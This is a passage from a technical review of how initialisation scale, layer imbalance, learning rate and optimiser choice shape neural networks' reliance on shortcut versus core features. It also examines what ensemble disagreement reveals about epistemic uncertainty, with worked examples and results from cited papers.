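
When $\alpha$ is large, the square root is nearly constant, so all features with the same $\mu$ approach their targets at the same rate. When $\alpha$ is small, the rate depends on $\theta$ as before. With the same targets of 2 for the shortcut and 1 for the core feature, by the time the shortcut reaches half of its target, the core feature has reached 1% of its own for $\alpha = 0.01$, 12% for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 49% for $\alpha = 1$.

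These examples treat the shortcut and the core feature as uncorrelated, but they must be correlated if both predict the same labels. George and colleagues therefore also analyse a dataset with a strong shortcut, a weaker core feature and some noise unique to each example. The first pattern the model learns is then mostly the shortcut. If a tenth of the examples conflict and the core feature is very weak, this pattern contributes about 0.8 towards the correct label on matching examples and about 0.8 towards the wrong label on conflict examples. This pattern has more priority in the rich model than in the lazy one. George and colleagues also saw this difference early in training on CelebA and Waterbirds.

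### When scale changes the final solution

In the quadratic model with enough data, both regimes eventually reach the same targets, so initialisation scale changes only the order of learning and affects the trained network only if training stops early. This no longer holds when there are fewer training examples than features and many combinations of strengths fit the labels exactly.

Woodworth and colleagues prove which combination their two-weight model finds under squared error with very small training steps. Writing $\beta_i$ for the final strength of feature $i$, it is the exact fit that minimises

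$$Q_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha^2 \sum_i q\!\left(\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

For large $\alpha$, this amounts to minimising the sum of the squared strengths, which favours spreading the work over many features. For small $\alpha$, it amounts to minimising the sum of their absolute values, which favours a few strong features. A single training example with a label of 1 is enough to show the difference:

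| Feature values in the example | Core feature's share of the output, large scale | Core feature's share of the output, small scale |
|---|---|---|
| Core 1, shortcut 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Core 3, shortcut 1 | 90% | 100% |
| Core 1, shortcut 0.5 in each of 25 coordinates | 14% | 100% |

In the first row, the large-scale solution gives the core feature a strength of 0.1 and the shortcut 0.3, while the small-scale solution gives the core feature zero and the shortcut 1/3. In the second row, the core feature has the larger value, so the small-scale solution uses only the core feature. In the third row, the shortcut's 25 weak coordinates together produce most of the output at large scale, but each is weaker than the core feature, so the small-scale solution again uses only the core feature.

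A small initialisation scale therefore does not always lead to more shortcut use. The third row only loosely resembles a photograph whose background covers many pixels, because the model in this theorem has separate weights for each coordinate. A network with ordinary hidden layers can combine many pixels into one strong background feature, which would make the photograph case closer to the first row.

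The change between the extremes is gradual. In the first row, the core feature's strength is 0.0997 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.029 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.0015 at $\alpha = 0.01$. For some problems, the model gets close to the small-scale limit only if $\alpha$ is exponentially small. Training from such a small scale is also slow, because gradient descent makes no progress when all the weights are zero and very little when they are close to zero. Woodworth and colleagues prove that deeper versions of the model don't need nearly so small a scale. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initialisations were at the edge of the lazy regime, so moderate changes in scale may matter in practice.

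When the initialisation scale is large, the solution also depends on the relative sizes of the initial weights. The model minimises the sum of $\beta_i^2 / w_{0,i}^2$, where $w_{0,i}$ is the relative size of feature $i$'s initial weights, so it relies more on features that start with larger weights. This dependence disappears in the small-scale limit, which affects how much ensemble members can differ.

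### The relative scale of the layers

A small overall scale doesn't guarantee rich training. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, show this with exact solutions for a linear network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = a\, w \cdot x$, where $w$ is the first layer and $a$ the second. If both layers have the same step size, the difference $a^2 - \lVert w \rVert^2$ stays constant during training, and the tangent kernel is

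$$K(x, x') = a^2\, x \cdot x' + (w \cdot x)(w \cdot x').$$

Suppose $a$ and $\lVert w \rVert$ both start at 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and if the task requires a product of 1, both must grow to about 1. The kernel then grows about a hundredfold, so training is rich. If $a$ instead starts at 10 and $\lVert w \rVert$ at 0.001, the product is again 0.01, but $\lVert w \rVert$ only has to reach 0.1 and $a$ barely moves. The first term of the kernel stays at about $100\, x \cdot x'$, so training is lazy despite the small initial output.

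If the first layer starts large and the second small, the second term dominates, and the network can quickly change its output only along the initial direction of $w$. It first fits what it can in that direction, and then $w$ slowly turns towards the right one. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich regime.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with many hidden units and several outputs, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. When the two layers are balanced and the initial weights already point along the task's features, each feature's strength follows the same S-shaped curve as in the quadratic model with $\mu = 1$, so the example with targets of 2 and 1 still applies. When one layer is much larger than the other, every feature approaches its target at the same exponential rate, which depends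 only on the size of the imbalance. A large difference in scale between the layers can therefore stop a linear network from learning the shortcut faster, even if the overall scale is small.

An imbalance between the layers' initial weights affects ReLU networks differently from linear ones. Each ReLU unit is active only for inputs on one side of a boundary, and the direction of its first-layer weights sets that boundary. If those weights start very small and the output weights start large, even slight changes to the first-layer weights can turn them sharply and change which inputs activate the unit. The kernel then changes and training is rich, whereas the same imbalance makes training lazy in the linear network. The opposite imbalance leaves the boundaries almost fixed, so training is lazy, at least at first. Kunin and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a smaller network,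 and got the lowest test loss with a small overall scale and relatively large output weights.

### A linear feature among nonlinear ones

In the models so far, features differ only in strength. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, compare a feature that separates the classes linearly with features that need a more complex boundary. Their theorem concerns inputs whose coordinates are independent given the label. The first coordinate is at least $\gamma$ for one class and at most $-\gamma$ for the other, with $\gamma \geq 1$. No single threshold on any other coordinate separates the classes, but a nonlinear rule on at least one of them does. For example, that coordinate might be 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other.

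The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units, starts in the rich regime and minimises cross-entropy. If training converges, and under some technical conditions, its output is proportional to

$$\max(0,\, 1 + \gamma x_1) - \max(0,\, 1 - \gamma x_1).$$

The hidden units have collapsed into two types, and the network's output depends only on $x_1$, even if many of the other coordinates could classify the data perfectly. If $x_1$ is the shortcut and the core feature is nonlinear, the network classifies every conflict image according to the shortcut. If $x_1$ is the core feature, the same bias keeps the network from using nonlinear shortcuts.

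LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR theorem, in which the network also learns a linear shortcut in preference to the XOR, covers networks of finite width and a range of small initialisation scales. At the smallest scale, the network is trained on far more examples than it would need to learn the XOR without the shortcut, but still fails to learn it. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the smaller initial weights slow the learning of the XOR, the core feature, even more.

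Morwani and colleagues prove a weaker result for lazy networks. It covers one dataset, in which the first coordinate is either $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ at least 7, and there are many other coordinates of the kind in the example above. Replacing those other coordinates with another example's values never changes the predicted label, though it may change the network's confidence. A lazy network's predicted label can therefore also depend on a single feature.

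Morwani and colleagues then trained small networks with one hidden layer on the 2,048 features that a pretrained ResNet50 extracts from Waterbirds photographs. In the rich regime, the first-layer weights came to concentrate on a few directions. In the lazy regime, they stayed spread out, but the predictions still depended mainly on a few directions. To test this, the researchers kept an image's values along those directions and replaced everything else with another image's values:

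| Regime | Directions kept | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Lazy | 6 | 90.5% | 89.7% |

The difference between the regimes is small here, and the test doesn't show whether the directions represent the bird or the background. The two settings roughly match two common initialisation schemes, Xavier and Kaiming, so an engineer could switch regimes unintentionally.

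Ignoring irrelevant features can help a network generalise. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes networks trained on an XOR task with one region of the inputs held out. Those with small initial weights ignored irrelevant differences between inputs and gave correct answers in the held-out region. Lazy networks kept a high-dimensional, essentially random representation of the inputs and failed there.

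### Noise and the choice of optimiser

Most of these results assume gradient descent with tiny steps on the whole training set. Under those conditions, a linear network with a small initial scale learns features one at a time, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives the time to learn each feature as proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is the feature's strength. Muon is an optimiser that evens out the sizes of an update's components. An idealised version of it learns all the features together, even when the initial scale is small.

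Training on small batches can make a network learn features one at a time again, even with the Muon optimiser. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show for deep linear models that when the noise from small batches is large compared with the gradient, Muon's average update becomes roughly proportional to the ordinary gradient. An experiment that varies only the initialisation scale may therefore give different results with a different optimiser or batch size.

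According to *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025), the learning rate and the size of the output weights also help determine the regime, and two networks in the rich regime can still learn quite different features. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that training with noisy steps of ordinary size can erase effects of the initial weights that would survive under infinitely small steps. Initialisation scale may therefore affect the final solution less in practice than the theorems suggest.

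## Theory: where ensemble members are free to differ

A member's random initial weights can change its predictions only where the training data leave something undetermined. In a linear model, the data leave some directions of the input space undetermined, and the members' predictions scatter around a common average along those directions. In a network that learns features, the initial weights can also determine which of several adequate features a member uses.

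### Directions that the training data leave free

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derives the exact variance of an ensemble of linear models with more weights than training examples. Each member predicts $f(x) = w \cdot x$. It starts from random weights $w_0$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, the initialisation scale. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the training inputs and let $y$ hold their labels. For squared error, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

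$$-X^\top (Xw - y),$$

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training therefore never changes the part of $w_0$ that is perpendicular to all of them. If $P_N$ is the projection onto these free directions, training ends at

$$w_\infty = P_N w_0 + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

The second term is the shortest weight vector that fits the labels, and it is the same for every member. The first term is what remains of the member's random start. It adds $w_0 \cdot P_N x$ to the prediction for an input $x$, so the variance across members is

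$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2.$$

If $x$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, $P_N x$ is zero and all members make exactly the same prediction, even if $x$ looks nothing like the training data. For any other $x$, the spread of their predictions is proportional to the initialisation scale.

### A conflict input with two features

This example, which isn't from Young's paper, applies the theorem to a shortcut. Suppose the only training input has a core feature of 1, a shortcut feature of 3 and the label 1. The shortest weight vector that fits it has a weight of 0.1 on the core feature and 0.3 on the shortcut. The two-weight model of Woodworth and colleagues reaches the same weights when its initialisation scale is large.

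On the conflict input $(1, -3)$, the average prediction is $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$. A negative prediction follows the shortcut and a positive one follows the core feature. The component of this input along the training input is $-0.8 \times (1, 3)$, which leaves $(1.8, -0.6)$ as the free part. Its squared length is 3.6, so the standard deviation of predictions across members is $1.90\alpha$.

| Initialisation scale $\alpha$ | Standard deviation | Members that follow the core feature | Pairs with different labels |
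|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.001% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 20% | 32% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 34% | 45% |
| 10 | 19.0 | 48% | 50% |

At a scale of 0.1, almost all members follow the shortcut, so an ensemble of ordinary size gives no warning. At a scale of 1, about a third follow the core feature. The average is −0.8 at every scale, so a very large ensemble still gives the wrong answer, but at a scale of 1 the disagreement among its members shows that the input is unusual.

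The input $(1, 0)$ lacks the shortcut altogether. Its average prediction is 0.1, with a standard deviation of $0.95\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, about 15% of members get the label wrong and a quarter of all pairs disagree. Disagreement within the same ensemble can therefore flag a missing shortcut without flagging a misleading one. Every member predicts exactly 10 for $(10, 30)$, which is far larger than the training input but points in the same direction.

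Adding the conflict input to the training set, with its correct label of 1, leaves the members no freedom to differ. Only one pair of weights (1 for the core feature and 0 for the shortcut) fits both examples, so every member ignores the shortcut. With many noise coordinates, a model could instead memorise the conflict example, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment.

The features in this model are the inputs themselves, so training is always lazy, and the initialisation scale only sets how much of the random initialisation remains after training. In a neural network, a larger scale can also move training from the rich regime to the lazy one, so the table doesn't predict how a real ensemble would respond to a change of scale.

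### Variance as a measure of missing knowledge

Young checked the formula on models with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using 256 members at each of eleven initialisation scales between about 0.03 and 10. Across ten repeats, the median relative error was 1.9%, about what sampling error alone would produce after averaging ten such ensembles. The experiment confirms the algebra but involves no neural networks.

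Engineers often treat the variance of an ensemble as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from noise in the labels. In the linear model, if the true weights are random with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance for input $x$ after seeing the data is $\tau^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times this value. With $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is a hundred times too small.

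This factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. That ranking may be enough to detect OOD inputs. The result assumes that all directions of the true weights are equally likely. If some features are more plausible than others in advance, the ranking can be wrong as well.

Young credits the mechanism to Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), who showed that ensemble members can act as samples from the correct Bayesian distribution if their initial weights come from the right prior and training keeps them tied to it. Ordinary deep ensembles don't meet these conditions.

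### When training removes disagreement

Young's collapse theorem covers the opposite case, in which the training objective has a single best predictor. It assumes that the networks can represent this predictor and that, with enough training, almost every random seed leads close to it. Any bounded, continuous measure of disagreement that is zero when members agree then tends to zero for any number of members, even though the epistemic uncertainty in the problem stays the same.

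In Young's example, a hidden coin flip determines which of two labels has a 90% probability in one region of the input space. All the training data come from another region, where the labels don't depend on the coin. In the first region, the entropy of the label is 0.325 nats for someone who knows the result of the flip and 0.693 nats for someone who doesn't. The difference, 0.368 nats, is the epistemic uncertainty, and no amount of data from the training region reduces it.

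Mutual information would report this value correctly if half the members predicted 10% and the other half 90%. But the best single prediction is 50%, and training leads every member there. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem and repeated the experiment ten times:

| Training steps | Mutual information of the ensemble | True epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.231 | 0.368 |
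| 30,000 | 0.00035 | 0.368 |

The early value is closer to the truth only by coincidence, because it reflects differences between the random starts. The trained members agree, but they all predict about 50%, so the entropy of their average prediction remains high. In the XOR theorem of LaBonte and Muthukumar, by contrast, members agree on the wrong label.

A perfect shortcut creates the same lack of information, because if the shortcut and the core feature agree on every training image, the training data doesn't determine which one gives the label when they conflict. But Young's networks learned to hedge because they trained on a stream of new tasks, each with its own coin flip. A deep ensemble trains on a single fixed dataset, and Young considers the linear result a closer match for that.

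*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar collapse in networks trained on graph data. The epistemic part of the ensembles' uncertainty was close to zero in both regression and classification, while the part due to noise remained fairly large. The ensembles' modest benefit came almost entirely from better predictions. The cause of the collapse may differ from the one in Young's theorem.

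*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* is more favourable to ensembles. It compares the mutual information of ensembles with a separate estimate of the uncertainty due to random training. The two differed in size by about 10% and had a correlation of about 0.95. Random training is the larger source of uncertainty, so ensembles capture most of an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that becomes correct as the dataset grows. This is compatible with Young's result, which concerns questions that more data of the same kind would never settle.

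### Two sources of noise in wide networks

A wide network in the lazy regime is also a linear model, but its features come from its random initial weights. This gives members a second way to differ. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the prediction of such a network after training with squared error,

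$$f(x) = f_0(x) + K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the network's output before training and $K$ is its tangent kernel. Both depend on the random weights. Function noise comes from $f_0$, and training removes it at the training inputs but not everywhere else. Kernel noise comes from $K$, which sets how strongly each training label influences the prediction at $x$. Two members with no function noise can still disagree about a conflict image because they give different weight to the training images that resemble it.

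Young's formula is the special case in which $f_0(x) = w_0 \cdot x$ and every member has the kernel $x \cdot x'$, so only function noise remains. Multiplying the network's output by a constant multiplies function noise by the same constant but doesn't affect kernel noise on its own, because the constant cancels in $K(x, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}$. The effect of initialisation scale in the example above therefore applies only to function noise, as long as training stays lazy.

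For a network with $h$ units per layer, the variance due to kernel noise and the variance from its interaction with function noise both shrink in proportion to $1/h$. In an infinitely wide lazy network, only function noise remains. If the initial output is also zero, all members are identical.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies kernel noise without function noise. Each ensemble member has a fixed random hidden layer with more units than there are training examples, and trains only its output weights, starting from zero. The paper proves that averaging infinitely many such members gives the same prediction as one infinitely wide model at every input. The infinite ensemble therefore follows the shortcut on a conflict image whenever that model does.

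The variance around this average is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if the member became infinitely wide. Dern and colleagues show that this variance matches a Bayesian measure of uncertainty, up to a constant factor, when the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, but not in general. With 200 ReLU features and six training points, the two measures differed considerably from one input to another.

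Kobayashi and colleagues removed function noise from ordinary networks by subtracting each network's initial output. They removed kernel noise by starting all members from the same weights and giving each one the initial output of a different untrained network. They then measured how well the ensemble's variance separated OOD images from ordinary ones. The score is the probability that a random OOD image has a higher variance than a random ordinary image, so 0.5 is chance.

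| Remaining noise | Digits against clothing, small network | CIFAR-10 against house numbers, small network | CIFAR-10 against scenes, small network | CIFAR-10 against house numbers, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.974 | 0.557 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Kernel noise only | 0.924 | 0.554 | 0.791 | 0.899 |
| Function noise only | 0.988 | 0.455 | 0.864 | 0.894 |

Neither source is better on every dataset. In the small networks, removing one of them changed scores by up to 0.10. In the wide ResNet trained with cross-entropy loss, removing one changed no score on the five OOD datasets by more than 0.006. When the same ResNet was trained with squared error, removing kernel noise lowered its scores by up to 0.05. The two sources probably explain less of the disagreement in networks that train far from the lazy regime.

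### Several features that would each be enough

In the lazy models, every member is a noisy copy of the same average predictor. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) describes a different kind of variation, in which members learn different features. This happens when the data have a "multi-view" structure, meaning that several features are each enough to recognise a class. For example, a network can recognise a car by its wheels, windows or headlights, but a photograph from the front may not show the wheels.

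They illustrate this with two classes that have two features each. Both features of the correct class appear in 80% of the images, and only one appears in the other 20%. Every image also contains a trace of the other class at a tenth of the normal strength.

Gradient descent on cross-entropy loss quickly learns one feature per class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images (all those with both features and half of those with only one). Gradient starvation then sets in, and the network memorises the remaining 10% from their noise. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on the test set without learning the second feature.

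If the two features are equally strong, each member has an even chance of learning either one. An ensemble can then do much better than its members. If a car's wheels are missing from an image, the members that rely on wheels respond only to the weak trace of the other class, while those that rely on headlights respond strongly to the car. In the two-class example, just one of five members relying on headlights is enough to make the average output correct. The probability that all five fail to learn the headlights is 1 in 32.

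Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for two-layer convolutional networks, with many classes and two features per class. Let $\mu$ be the share of images in which one feature is nearly absent:

| Predictor | Test error |
|---|---|
| Single network | between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ |
| Ensemble | at most $0.001\mu$ |
| Single network trained to match the ensemble's outputs | at most $0.001\mu$ |
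| Single network trained to match another single network | at most $0.26\mu$ |

Their introduction gives a looser bound of $0.01\mu$ for the ensemble. The single network gets about half of these images wrong because it has learned only one of each class's two features. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) builds on this analysis and reaches the same accuracy, nearly 50%, on images that show a single feature.

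The third row shows that one network has the capacity for both features. The ensemble's outputs reflect the weak trace of the other class, and a network can match them only by learning the features behind that trace. Ordinary labels provide little training signal for a second feature once the first one fits the data.

### How the random start picks a feature

Each class in this model has $m$ hidden units with random initial weights. For feature $\ell$, let $\Lambda_\ell$ be the best initial alignment that any of these units has with it, and let $S_\ell$ be the feature's strength in the training images. A unit's output grows like $z^q$ for small inputs $z$, with $q$ at least 3, so the alignment grows at a rate roughly proportional to $S_\ell \Lambda_\ell^{q-1}$. Feature 1 wins if

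$$\frac{\Lambda_1}{\Lambda_2} > \left(\frac{S_2}{S_1}\right)^{1/(q-2)},$$

apart from a small safety margin.

This kind of growth turns a small lead into a large one. With $q = 4$, two equally strong features and initial alignments of 0.12 and 0.10, the second alignment has reached only 0.18 when the first reaches 1. With exponential growth, as in the early phase of the quadratic model of George and colleagues, the first would still be only 20% ahead.

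The steep growth also explains why the random start matters at a small initialisation scale. In the two-weight linear model of Woodworth and colleagues, the effect of members' different starting weights disappears as the scale approaches zero. In the multi-view model, the feature a member learns depends on the ratio of the alignments, which does not change when all the initial weights shrink together. Members could therefore learn different features at a scale where the linear model's members would all agree.

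Allen-Zhu and Li don't study shortcuts, but their rule suggests how often members would differ if one of the two features were a shortcut. $S_\ell$ is an average of the feature's strength raised to the power $q$, so small differences in strength become large differences in $S_\ell$. With $q = 4$ and 100 hidden units per class, about 6% of members would learn the core feature if the shortcut were 20% stronger, and about 0.2% would if the shortcut were 40% stronger. (These percentages are calculated from the rule, ignoring the safety margin.) Members would therefore differ often only if the two features were about equally strong.

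An ensemble also gains less on a conflict image than on an image with a missing feature. A member that relies on a missing feature produces a weak output, so a minority of other members can correct it. On a conflict image, a member that relies on the shortcut produces a strong output for the wrong class. If 30% of members rely on the core feature and all outputs are equally strong, the ensemble gets the label wrong, although 42% of member pairs disagree.

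### Experiments on CIFAR-100

Allen-Zhu and Li compared ordinary networks with linearised ones on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained ten networks separately and averaged their outputs, then trained a single network to match this ensemble's outputs, a method called distillation. They also trained the sum of ten networks as one model.

| Network | Single | Ensemble of ten | Sum of ten, trained together | Distilled from the ensemble |
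|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| Linearised ResNet-10 | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% |

The single-network figure is the average of ten runs for the ordinary networks and the best of ten for the linearised one. The individual ResNet-34s had very similar accuracies, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points, but their ensemble was about five points better, so they must have made different mistakes.

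An ensemble of linearised networks also improves accuracy, but it does so by pooling ten sets of random features. Training the ten networks together improves accuracy further. Distillation fails because a single linearised network doesn't have the other networks' features. Training ten ordinary networks together doesn't help, perhaps because once one of them fits the images, the others have little left to learn. Distillation does give a single ordinary network much of the ensemble's advantage, so that network was able to learn the extra features.

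Ensembling networks trained from different random starts doesn't help on every dataset. When Allen-Zhu and Li used random Gaussian inputs and generated the labels with another network, ensembles were rarely better than single networks. In one case, the ensemble and the single network both scored 78.3%. This fits the theory, since these inputs have no multi-view structure, but it doesn't show which features members learn on photographs.

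More direct evidence comes from heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Ten separately trained ResNet-34s used different parts of the same cars to recognise them. However, the heatmaps cover only a few images and don't measure how much the members' features overlap.

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li divided the output channels of an early block of a trained network into eight groups and trained a new upper network on each group. For ResNet-28-2, a single network's accuracy fell from 76.1% with all channels to 70.8% with an eighth of them, but the accuracy of an ensemble of eight fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. Many images therefore contain several adequate sets of features. Since Allen-Zhu and Li assigned each member different channels, the result doesn't show that members would learn different features without this constraint.

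### Why this account needs feature learning

With fixed features and a penalty on large weights, squared error has a single minimum, and every member reaches it from any starting point. Without the penalty, members keep the part of their random start that training doesn't change, as in Young's formula, but their weights still vary around the same average. The random start can determine which of two features a member relies on only if the features compete during training and an early advantage for one of them grows.

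A training input with two equally strong features, $(1, 1)$, and a label of 1 makes the difference visible. The average linear member gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Members that learn features in the way Allen-Zhu and Li describe would end up near $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$. The conflict input $(1, -1)$ gives these results at an initialisation scale of 0.1:

| Members | Typical outputs | Pairs with different labels | Mutual information |
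|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | between −0.14 and 0.14 | 50% | 0.0025 |
| Each learns one feature | −1 or 1 | 50% | 0.11 |

Here a logistic function converts the outputs to probabilities. The disagreement rate is the same in both cases, but mutual information is more than forty times higher when the members have learned different features. A high disagreement rate can therefore come from members that have learned the same features and are nearly undecided.

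## Controlled experiments on single networks: which training choices change feature use

If experimenters know what the shortcut is, they can change one training choice at a time and score conflict images separately. The learning rate and the optimiser have had large effects on shortcut use in some datasets with planted shortcuts. Initialisation scale has had a smaller and less consistent effect, and the results for weight decay are contradictory. A network that gets conflict images wrong may still have learned the core feature, so how shortcut use is measured matters as much as the training choice.

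### Output scaling on CelebA and Waterbirds

The quadratic model of George and colleagues predicts that a network relies more on a shortcut early in training if its features change more. They tested this on photographs without changing the initial weights. Instead, they trained

$$f^\alpha(x) = f_0(x) + \alpha\,\big(f(x) - f_0(x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the output of an ordinary network and $f_0$ is its output before training. They also divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, so that each step changes the output by about the same amount at any $\alpha$ but moves the weights only $1/\alpha$ as far. At $\alpha = 100$, the weights barely move and training is nearly lazy. Ordinary training corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ the features change more than usual.

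Output scaling can substitute for initialisation scale because larger initial weights have much the same effect as a larger output multiplier. Matching a multiplier of 100 would require making every weight 4.6 times as large in a plain three-layer ReLU network, but only 1.3 times as large in an 18-layer one. However, larger weights also magnify the initial output, which the output-scaling formula leaves unchanged. Output scaling therefore doesn't reproduce the effect of initialisation scale on function noise, the part of ensemble disagreement that comes from the initial outputs.

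George and colleagues trained ResNet18 from random weights on 20,000 CelebA portraits. For Waterbirds, they started from a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its final layer. On each dataset, they compared runs with $\alpha$ at 0.5, 1 and 100 from the same starting weights, and measured accuracy separately on matching and conflict images.

Because the near-linear network learns more slowly, George and colleagues compared the runs at points where they were equally accurate on matching images, rather than after equal numbers of steps. Early in training, the near-linear run was more accurate on conflict images, in both the training and the test data. The three runs' accuracies later converged, though the two less linear runs did slightly better on Waterbirds. Output scaling thus mainly changed the order of learning, as in the quadratic model.

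The run with $\alpha = 100$ also used a learning rate 10,000 times smaller, which could have caused the difference. To check this, George and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, 15% of them randomly labeled, at learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001. When compared at equal training progress, the accuracy curves were the same for every learning rate, at least in the first part of training, but differed when $\alpha$ changed.

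In the same task, the ordinary network spent more of its training on the correct labels before it began to memorise the wrong ones. Mislabelled images and conflict images both contradict the majority pattern, so the preference for that pattern helps with mislabelled images and hurts with conflict images.

These results don't cover standard batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using the statistics of each training batch. Output scaling would magnify small changes in those statistics, so George and colleagues left batch normalisation out or froze it.

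### Learning rate

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained most of their networks to fit every training image, so the differences they found persist to the end of training. They generally kept the learning rate constant, used no penalty on large weights and averaged results over at least three seeds. Except on CelebA, they measured accuracy on test data in which the shortcut no longer favours the correct label.

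| Dataset and share of conflict images in training | Network | Lowest accuracy across learning rates | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons and stars, 10% | Fully connected | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Parity, 10% | Fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% |
| Colored-MNIST, 2.5% | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored-MNIST, 2.5% | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, 2.5% | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
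| MNIST-CIFAR, 10% | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

In the parity task, the label depends on whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones, and the shortcut is the parity of a shorter list. Double MNIST images contain two digits, and the brighter one is the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR images join a CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit, which is the shortcut. This version of Colored-MNIST has ten classes, and the digit's shape always determines the label.

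Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, though Barsbey and colleagues excluded rates high enough to make training diverge or test accuracy fall drastically. Larger networks were more sensitive to the learning rate. On Colored-MNIST, the choice of rate changed accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates make the network confidently wrong about conflict images. All the networks follow the shortcut at first. With a large learning rate, the weights and outputs then grow quickly, so the conflict images come to dominate the gradient under cross-entropy. If 2.5% of the images are conflict images with a margin of $-m$, and the rest are matching images with a margin of $m$, the conflict images supply 6.5% of the gradient at $m = 1$ but 79% at $m = 5$. The next steps push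 strongly against the shortcut. With a small learning rate, this pressure is missing, and the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the conflict images.

Accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflict images during training, which supports this account. However, a large learning rate might raise both separately, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause.

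Puli and colleagues suggested instead that large learning rates bring the margins of different examples closer together. If so, a higher learning rate should bring the average loss on matching images closer to the average loss on conflict images. Barsbey and colleagues found the opposite on two datasets. On Colored-MNIST, the ratio of the two losses was 0.0034 at a high learning rate and 0.0039 at a low one. On Double MNIST, it was 0.0000074 at a high learning rate and 0.0095 at a low one.

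Other settings can produce much of the same gain. Barsbey and colleagues varied several of them for ResNet18, and the best accuracy from each was:

| Setting varied | Colored-MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 47.5% | 96.4% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 46.2% | 96.6% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 46.4% | 95.7% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 89.7% | 47.1% | 97.1% |
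| Focal loss, which emphasises hard examples | 91.8% | 40.4% | 95.9% |
| Penalty on squared weights, at a high learning rate | 94.3% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

The lowest accuracies in the first five rows' sweeps were 68–72%, 24–26% and 85–88% on the three datasets. Tuning batch size or momentum gave accuracies within two points of those from tuning the learning rate on every dataset, perhaps because they also change the size or the noise of training steps. All these figures are the best of several settings by test accuracy, so they are somewhat optimistic.

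The learning rate seems to matter mainly at the start. On ordinary CIFAR-10, dropping it from 0.1 to 0.001 after 1,000 steps preserved almost all the benefit of the high rate. George and colleagues found that the learning rate made no difference, but their highest rate was 0.01, and they studied wrong labels rather than a shortcut.

### The optimiser and the initial weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, another widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient. If the gradient is 1 for a weight on the shortcut and 0.1 for a weight on the core feature, SGD moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, whereas Adam's first step moves both equally.

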